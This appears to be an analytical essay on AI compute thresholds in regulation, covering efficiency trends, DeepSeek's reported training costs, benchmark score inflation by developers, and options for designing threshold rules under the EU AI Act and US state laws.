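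The leveling-off is the best argument for thresholds in this data, but it may not last. For most benchmarks, the number of tokens at which the best score occurred grew over time. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that stop benefiting from extra inference beyond the most they used on a task in training from newer models that keep improving far past that point. Tillman expects the limit to rise further as developers get better at managing long contexts and teams of agents. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis also leaves out the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the best.

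Developers would have pursued all of this without a compute threshold, because some customers will pay a lot for better answers. Ord notes that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to its most inference-heavy version.

### Why a 13-fold fall in cost is not a 13-fold fall in compute

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. At the start of 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

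The price of using a model with a given level of performance has fallen to a thirteenth of last year's. That price includes the seller's profit, so the fall does not show that the training compute needed has dropped by as much. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium at first and lose it to competition, which lowers the price without reducing the amount of computation.

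Chips have also become cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) try to separate these causes. They look at models whose parameters anyone can download, since competition between hosts should keep markups low, and adjust for falling hardware prices. Overall, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After both steps, the decline is about a factor of 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

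Even that figure is about inference. Developers can train smaller models on more text, which makes inference cheaper but doesn't save any training compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that they have been doing this for years. Models have shrunk by about half every 15 months relative to the size Hoffmann's scaling law recommends for their training compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides the estimate relevant to thresholds. It places models that were tested on different benchmarks on a single capability scale and compares their positions with their training compute. At fixed compute, better methods add about 0.297 points a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, so a year of better methods raises capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

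| Source | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a benchmark score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a benchmark score, for the best-value models | 5–10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | The same, without hardware and competition | About 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability | About 6 |

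If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, would have taken about 3 × 10^23 two years later. A model trained with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore be much stronger in 2026 than when lawmakers chose the threshold, even if no one had tried to avoid it.

Prices are a bad guide to this question, partly because the results depend heavily on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found that they roughly halved in a year after adjusting for quality. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that running the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as older levels of performance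 became cheap.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and performance was already breaking down. Her main evidence came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. She found that a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model of the day. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. She attributed the smaller models' gains to better data and training techniques, such as removing duplicate text and teaching models to follow instructions.

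These comparisons measure size in parameters, which exaggerates the difference in compute. Falcon 180B, for instance, used only about five times as much training compute as Llama 3 8B, because it was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. A single excellent small model can also outperform every mediocre large one. Her plot shows that a large model can perform badly, which is a problem for anyone who treats compute as a measure of risk, but it doesn't show how well compute predicts performance in general.

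Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, answer that question with a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of their data comes from the same leaderboard. They measure performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and calculate compute from parameters and tokens. They leave out reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. Their equation is:

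log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. A model that scores 50%, after adjusting for guessing, should score about 69% with ten times the compute. The period effect captures methods that spread across the industry, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The remainder is specific to each model.

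Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in performance. Among models from the same company, after accounting for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. If that variation follows a bell curve, a model trained with a tenth of another's compute would beat it about one time in eight, and one trained with a hundredth would do so about one time in 80. Such a spread would produce examples like Hooker's.

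Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues break down the gain between the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, GPT-4.5. They do the same for the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15%:

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
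| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Between the two frontier models, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. They estimate that it explains 80–90% of the performance of top models. (This is a breakdown of particular scores, so it does not conflict with the 32% for variation across all models.)

The frontier result relies on an outsider's guess that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch, no known model had reached even 10^26 FLOP, a fortieth of that amount, before the month GPT-4.5 was released. If the true figure were a tenth of the guess, the same equation would still attribute about 85% of the gain to compute. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models that depend on such guesses, and compute remained the main driver. A more serious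 weakness is that among the larger half of major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by only 0.47. Using that value in the equation, compute would account for about 70% of the gain.

Below the frontier, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50. Part of this saving comes from compute that the formula leaves out. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining it on 94 billion tokens with the original as its teacher. Mertens and colleagues use a total of 10^21.4 FLOP, which matches the compute for the retraining alone. They also estimate that Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. But Microsoft trained models such as phi-4 on text from stronger models, and the formula omits the compute behind that text.

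But this loosening can't be a response to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The data ends five months before the EU's duties began, and the models with the largest savings used less than a hundredth of the compute that would have triggered those duties. Although developers were getting more from the same compute, Mertens and colleagues found no significant change over the period in how much an increase in compute improved performance.

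### DeepSeek's reasons for using little compute

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a strong model trained with little compute, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Three possible reasons for using so little are a shortage of chips, the cost of serving users, and the EU's threshold.

American export rules affected DeepSeek's design. Its engineers reserved part of every H800 for managing traffic between chips, which would have been less useful on an H100 with its faster links. The number of chips also limited training compute. According to DeepSeek's technical report, pre-training took a little under two months on 2,048 chips. Reaching 10^25 FLOP on the same chips would have taken more than five months.

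The cost of serving users explains other choices DeepSeek made. Its model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it stores a compressed record of each conversation, which mainly saves memory when people use the model. DeepSeek trained it on about 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the ratio that Hoffmann's results imply is optimal for a conventional model. A company that cared only about saving training compute would not have used so many tokens per parameter.

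The EU's threshold explains almost nothing about how much compute DeepSeek used. DeepSeek could have used three times as much and stayed below the threshold. Even with the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, the total would be only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The duties attached to the threshold also did not start until eight months after the release.

If DeepSeek's efficiency is partly a result of regulation, then, the regulation is American chip policy. That would be a genuine example of the Lucas critique, since a rule about exports changed how a company turned compute into capability. But the effect may be smaller than DeepSeek's reputation suggests. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, the lowest figure for any of the ten major developers they studied, and too imprecise to rule out no advantage at all. (They did not include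 its reasoning models.)

A larger supply of chips would help distinguish the effects of chip scarcity from those of serving costs. A company held back by scarcity should then use much more training compute, while one mainly trying to serve users cheaply should still keep its active parameters low.

### Tests that could isolate a policy effect

The simplest test is whether developers' efficiency changed when the law did, but this test can easily mislead. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on a broad index of capabilities roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so someone who looked at either company alone might credit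 the law.

Together, the two cases suggest that regulation didn't cause the speedups. Both companies faced the same law on the same dates but sped up about a year apart. nostalgebraist suggests the gap exists because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. A better timing test would track capability per unit of compute, since a company can also speed up by training bigger models. It would also have to allow for developers adjusting early, since they could have started when negotiators agreed on the AI Act's main terms in December 2023.

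Comparing jurisdictions is difficult because American and European companies that sell in the EU face the same threshold. Companies that sell only in China do not face it, but American chip rules give them a separate reason to use less compute. Comparing models that the same developer released in the EU with models it did not release there would be more informative. If the threshold matters, only the models released in the EU should show unusual efficiency just below 10^25 FLOP.

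Models can also be compared by size. Better training methods should help models on both sides of a threshold, while avoidance should produce unusually capable models just below it. To test for this, researchers could extend Mertens and colleagues' equation with a term that applies only to models trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and released after the duties began. A positive value would mean that these models are more capable for their compute than other models are. If the data vary as much as the earlier data did, and there are many other models for comparison, about 35 accurately measured models in that range would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of m. About nine would be enough to detect a quadrupling.

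The same test at 10^26 FLOP should give a weaker result if developers are responding to the law, because a company able to train a model that large can usually afford to comply. An equally strong effect at both levels might mean that the test was measuring something other than developers' response to the law.

Anthropic's chief science officer has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. This is weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding California's threshold, which took effect that January, because "most" suggests that at least one model was above it. In that case, keeping the others below would have done little to reduce Anthropic's obligations. The exact totals would be stronger evidence. Several models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would suggest that the threshold mattered, while totals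 scattered well below it would suggest that Anthropic didn't need more compute to get the models it wanted.

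## How do investors and customers affect the reported compute and capability?

Testing whether a law has changed the link between compute and capability requires each model's training compute and score. Companies publish these figures partly to win investors and customers, and they choose which ones to release, so they can distort the data without changing how they train their models.

### Big clusters and small budgets

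In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster "bigger than 100,000 H100s," larger than any he had seen other companies report. Elon Musk's xAI similarly promoted its Colossus data center in Memphis, and in February 2025 introduced Grok-3 as a model trained with ten times the compute of earlier leading models.

A cluster's size shows only how fast a company could compute if it used every chip. Meta later reported that it was training Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, on 32,000 chips, less than a third of the number Zuckerberg had mentioned. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the whole training run of Maverick, a smaller Llama 4 model, in a day. Estimates of Llama 4's training compute based on the cluster's size would therefore have been far too high.

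Not every leading company wants to be known for its hardware. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center, because revenue adds to profit and data centers add to losses.

Companies with fewer chips have a reason to advertise low costs, because low costs suggest skilled engineering. MiniMax gave a cost of about $0.53 million for its M1 reasoning model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, correctly lists this as the cost of the reinforcement-learning stage, which took 512 H800 chips three weeks. Before that stage, MiniMax had continued pre-training an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has about 46 billion active parameters, so this training took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the chip speed and price in DeepSeek's accounts, it would have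 cost about $3.4 million, more than six times the advertised figure.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known low cost is DeepSeek's figure for its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks it down by stage:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
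| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek says the total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The table also has no line for training the DeepSeek model that wrote V3's reasoning examples.

The 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million, and concluded that DeepSeek's model was consistent with earlier scaling laws. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was still about half of DeepSeek's, mostly because it assumed cheaper chips.

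As the figure spread, people stopped mentioning what it excluded. In late January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, many people took $5.6 million as the cost of building a rival to the best American models. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Academic reviews repeated the contrast. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares the $5.6 million with estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4, a model from March 2023, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o. In an example in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI fact-checker erred in the other direction by asserting that the figure was a community estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper.

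Llama 3.1 405B is a better comparison because Meta also published its chip-hours. Training it took 30.84 million hours on faster H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which rates V3 as equal or better. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3. Heim and Koessler's rate gives only $27 million, because it implies chips running about twice as fast as Meta's did. Some competitors' training costs were closer to V3's. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though he gave no breakdown.

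In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had taken a further 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price. SemiAnalysis had estimated in January that the servers available to DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, cost about $1.6 billion in total. That is an outsider's estimate for equipment with many uses, so it can't replace the $5.6 million figure for V3, but it shows that the cost of one run is a poor guide to the cost of being able to do it. DeepSeek's chief executive had also said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money, which doesn't fit the popular story that it succeeded on a tiny budget.

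### Choosing the best score

Customers move quickly to new models, which puts strong commercial pressure on developers to report high capability scores. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Each new model therefore has to look better than its predecessor and its competitors.

A developer can raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Suppose it enters 27 equally good versions on a leaderboard, and random error in the votes typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high. On the scale used by Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, a small advantage but enough to change the order of closely matched models.

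In practice, the versions differ, so the winner may be better, or it may only suit the Arena's voters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. A model that has learned to write answers voters like could rise in the rankings without getting better at programming or biology.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before the Llama 4 release.

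They also found that the largest companies received far more of the Arena's data, which is useful for training because it shows what users ask and prefer. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters received about 30% combined.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this data by training otherwise similar models on mixtures containing different shares of it. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The test and the training data came from the same kind of user, so this shows how well a model can learn a particular test rather than how much its general ability improved.

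Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed a Cohere model to users less often than its rivals. They disclosed this. The Arena's organizers disputed the conclusions and argued that it doesn't treat developers unfairly if they choose to submit fewer versions for testing. This is a better reply to the complaint about favoritism than to the statistical complaint, because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every developer is allowed to do it.

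### Llama 4's leaderboard entry

In April 2025, Meta advertised an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second on Arena with a rating of 1417. The released version ranked 32nd when the organizers added it a few days later.

The organizers said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's matches. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants." Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. He blamed the uneven quality users saw on software that still needed fixing.

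In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta as its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not run that team and had left on poor terms with some of Meta's leaders. But his account is consistent with the Arena entry, and Llama 4 is the clearest known case of a leading developer advertising a score that its released model could not match.

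### New questions and repeated ones

A developer can also raise scores unintentionally, because answers to public test questions end up on the web and then in training data. Testing models on new questions of the same difficulty can reveal this. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a public test of grade-school mathematics. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well on both.

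A single published score can also hide how inconsistently a model answers. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and only about 20% are public. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and variants.

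Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop is therefore not evidence that anyone trained on the questions, and Kelly and colleagues attribute it to the way the field designs its tests. The top five models have almost identical single-try scores, but their consistency scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%. A graph of single-try scores against compute would be nearly flat among these models even if more compute had made them more reliable.

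### How inflated figures bend the curve

If every developer inflated its scores by the same amount, a fitted curve would be too high but would have the right slope. The slope changes when some developers inflate more than others. In the multiplier model, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The table adds up to 4 points of inflation, first for the models with the most compute and then for those with the least:

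| Training compute (FLOP) | True score | Most inflation in large models | Most inflation in small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| 10^26 | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Apparent gain from ten times the compute | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Predicted score at 10^28 | 80 | 88 | 76 |

An investor using the third column would expect too much from the next big run, and a regulator using the fourth might decide too early that compute no longer matters. The evidence doesn't show which error is more common. Private testing on the Arena mostly helped large companies, but Scale AI found the biggest drops outside the leading models. Inflation that grows over time causes a different error, because it looks like progress in training methods.

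Distorted compute figures add to the problem. Suppose two models used 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and their true scores are 14 points apart, which is about 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the first developer boasts about how cheaply it trained its model, outsiders may record 10^24. If the second boasts about the size of its cluster, they may record 10^26. The recorded difference in compute is then a hundredfold, and the apparent gain from each tenfold increase falls to 7 points. Understating the smaller figure and overstating the larger one both make compute look less useful than it is.

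### One scaling law becomes three

Companies have also widened their claims about scaling beyond pre-training and prediction error. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published graphs showing that the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer each question. That November, newspapers reported that larger pre-training runs at several companies were improving models less than expected. Sam Altman responded on social media that "there is no wall."

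A week later Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors that scaling through pre-training was continuing. He called it "an empirical law, not a fundamental physical law," and said the industry had discovered two other ways to scale, post-training and inference. By January 2025 he was presenting all three as scaling laws. Nvidia sells chips for all three. In March Huang said that reasoning models and agents would need about 100 times more computation than people had expected a year earlier. In April OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning for o3 had shown the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pre-training.

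Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the scaling approach, called the change a shell game. If gains from pre-training shrink, a company can point to post-training, then to inference, so it never has to give up the general claim that more compute brings more capability. Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor, then all at Princeton, noted in December 2024 that industry leaders had abruptly switched from one kind of scaling to another, and advised readers not to rely on those leaders' forecasts.

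The reply is that each relation has its own data and can fail on its own. For reinforcement learning, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Using more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, they fitted a curve to the early part of a long run and accurately predicted how it would end. The three curves also have different shapes:

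| Compute that increases | What improves | Typical shape |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Prediction error | Falls by a fixed fraction for each multiple of compute, toward a floor |
| Reinforcement learning | Success on problems with checkable answers | An S-shaped curve with a ceiling that depends on the method |
| Inference | Score on a particular benchmark | Rises with the logarithm of compute, then levels off |

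The researchers have the stronger argument where they publish an equation and a prediction. Marcus's charge does apply to the loose version of the claim used in keynotes and earnings calls, which doesn't specify what should rise or by how much. Legal thresholds leave out users' inference compute, so the broader the claim companies make to investors, the less it supports a rule based on training compute.

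### What Anthropic's prospectus tells investors

Anthropic was founded partly on a belief in scaling. Contrary Research quotes an account of a group at OpenAI who believed models would keep getting better with more compute, with "almost no end to this," and who left to start a company. In its 2023 fundraising document, Anthropic acted on this belief by budgeting for one very large training run.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, ahead of selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so companies write it more carefully than a product announcement. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Revenue rose from $376 million to $11.6 billion a quarter over that period, so this spending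 must have grown about sixfold, to about $5.6 billion a quarter.

Those figures show that compute had become profitable to buy. They are weak evidence of how capability grows with training compute, because they include the cost of serving customers and depend on what customers will pay. Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of future compute. Azhar thinks the filing leaves open whether the company can grow fast enough to pay for it.

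The part of Anthropic's business plan closest to a scaling claim is about research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic has already begun, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the filing's warning that the company's models "increasingly perform our research." Under this plan, investors' money buys inference compute, the models use it to find better training methods, and those methods raise capability without a proportional increase in the next model's counted compute.

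### Does investment keep the curve going?

Companies that raise money by citing scaling laws have also spent it on work other than larger training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and other work besides the final training runs of released models. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million excludes the same kind of work. By paying for discoveries that make each new model better than the last, investment can help sustain the scaling trend, much as the chip industry's roadmap may have helped sustain Moore's law.

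This makes compute look more powerful than it is on its own. Suppose that whenever companies used ten times as much compute for a training run, they also spent enough on research to double the multiplier m. Scores would rise by 13 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but a company that increased compute tenfold without doing more research would gain only 10 points.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the gain at the frontier to compute, which suggests that research adds only modestly to the slope there. However, investors also paid for much of the progress shared across the industry. Because DeepSeek and others published their methods, some of that progress reached companies that had not paid for it.

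A fall in investment would affect both research and training runs, so progress could slow sharply even if every scaling law still held. Ample funding doesn't guarantee progress either. Meta gave up on Behemoth even though it had the cluster that Zuckerberg boasted about and the budget to use it.

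## Can a compute rule be designed to withstand gaming?

Regulators who want to keep using training compute can move the threshold, add a second test or check the figures developers report. Each remedy makes some kinds of avoidance harder but also gives developers something new to adjust. Counting more kinds of compute, or covering models distilled from large ones, would close particular gaps, while other remedies are more general.

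### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They assume that the total compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that 30–40% of it goes into training released models. They then divide that compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

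| Threshold | Models covered (median forecast) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| One tenth of the largest run so far | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload roughly steady, while either fixed threshold would cover more new models each year than the year before. These forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, but they also count models that developers may never offer in the EU. Kumar and Manning add that the rules could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold.

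A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far reduces the incentive to shrink a run, because it stays at a level that only rich companies reach. It therefore does not cover the mid-sized companies that have the most to gain from a smaller run. However, it does little about a developer that still wants to stay below it. The largest run so far can only grow, so the threshold never falls, and a model below it today will also be below it next year.

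If the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, companies can game it by changing the size of that run or the regulator's estimate of it. Suppose the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and the rule no longer covers new models between the two thresholds, including the company's own smaller ones. A company that wanted to burden its rivals could instead leave its largest run undisclosed, which would keep the threshold low. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warn that leading developers might disclose information strategically for such reasons.

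Uncertainty about training compute could move the threshold as far as deliberate gaming could. An outside guess puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, a threshold based on the guess would be ten times too high. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the overall trend in frontier models instead of a single run. Basing it on the fifth-largest run would have a similar effect, since no company could move it far alone.

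The EU already uses a relative threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. According to the European Commission, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much can happen below that level, since reinforcement learning with about a fifth as much compute as pre-training made it far better at competition mathematics. If another company had done the same to DeepSeek's base model, it would have been under the limit. (The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly.)

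### Raising the line or lowering it

Scheduled reviews would let officials consider more than the size of the largest training run. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the EU's threshold for systemic risk twice a year and raising it now from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would prefer that the AI Office examine the 10 to 20 most advanced. Because frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, they would set each new threshold on the expectation that compute will double over the next six months.

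Efficiency gains pull the other way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Starting from 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, the two aims give very different thresholds after two years:

| Aim | Yearly change | Threshold in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the largest runs | × 4.5 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Keep covering the same capability | ÷ 6 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

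The second threshold would fall to 10^23 in early 2027. The European Commission considers models general-purpose starting at that level, so nearly every general-purpose model would count as a systemic risk.

No single schedule for changing the threshold can suit both a law aimed at the most advanced models and a law aimed at a specific danger. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. If a law is meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons, there is more reason to lower it, because that help is still dangerous after a stronger model appears. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt to a danger over time. They would use other rules to deal with the spread of capabilities and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because lowering it would bring in many old models.

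Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also reduce the incentive to shrink runs, because most developers able to train such a model can afford to comply. But developers could then use more distillation and other help that the rule doesn't count while staying under the threshold. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the presumption would cover about 84 fewer models by the end of 2028. Behemoth, the teacher of Meta's Llama 4 models, would have been below the higher threshold, at about 5 × 10^25.

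Revising the threshold on a schedule gives developers a reason to game the review. A developer with a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP could delay its release by two months if it expected the threshold to rise in July. It could also choose which results to show officials before the review. Erben and colleagues recognize both problems and lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, although this would give developers less certainty. To help them plan, the body could publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, but developers could also use these to decide how long to delay a release.

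The European Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law by using a delegated act, a measure that updates details of existing legislation. It has said that it could also add further thresholds this way. According to *Beyond FLOPs*, an article by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027 whether SB 53's definition of a frontier model is still accurate.

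### A second trigger for money

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that a model meeting either one would fall under the rules. They point out that a developer can substitute one for the other. Text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while text written by models is cheap but takes a lot. A developer could therefore avoid a compute threshold by hiring more writers, but a cost threshold would catch it.

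In the multiplier model, a developer spent $6 million on a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and $24 million on data and research that made the model perform like one trained with four times the compute. The run is below the EU's threshold, but the total of $30 million would exceed a cost trigger of $20 million. Cost is also easier to establish than compute when a developer buys data or model access, because the supplier sends an invoice but may not reveal how much compute it used.

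Two triggers will not catch a developer who gains extra capability with little compute and little money. Training on text extracted from a competitor's model can make this possible.

The cost trigger also gives developers more to gain from accounting choices. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 rested on an assumed rental price for chips. A rule would have to specify how to price chips that a company owns and how to divide research spending among several models. Erben and colleagues add that a fixed sum buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. A $7 million trigger equivalent to 10^25 FLOP would therefore correspond to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP two years later, unless someone adjusted it.

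A law that covers only models meeting both a compute test and a cost test is easier to avoid than one that covers models meeting either. Apart from a clause on distillation, New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a run had to reach roughly 1.4 × 10^26 before the law applied. Developers could avoid the law by keeping either compute or cost below its threshold, and the cost test would have excluded larger runs as chips improved. New York dropped this definition in March 2026, but Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe an Arizona bill, HB 4098, with the same criteria.

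### Rules for whole companies

A law can also regulate developers instead of individual models. Casper and colleagues mention this option, along with regulating families of related models, because a company may release many versions that differ only slightly. If one model above the threshold brought all of a company's models under the rules, the company would gain nothing by keeping its next model just below the threshold. If the law also counted unreleased models, the company couldn't avoid the rules by training a large model and selling only smaller ones distilled from it.

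California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The law therefore doesn't cover a company with $10 billion in revenue whose very capable model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The revenue test spares small developers a burden, but it doesn't stop large ones from avoiding the law by staying below the compute threshold.

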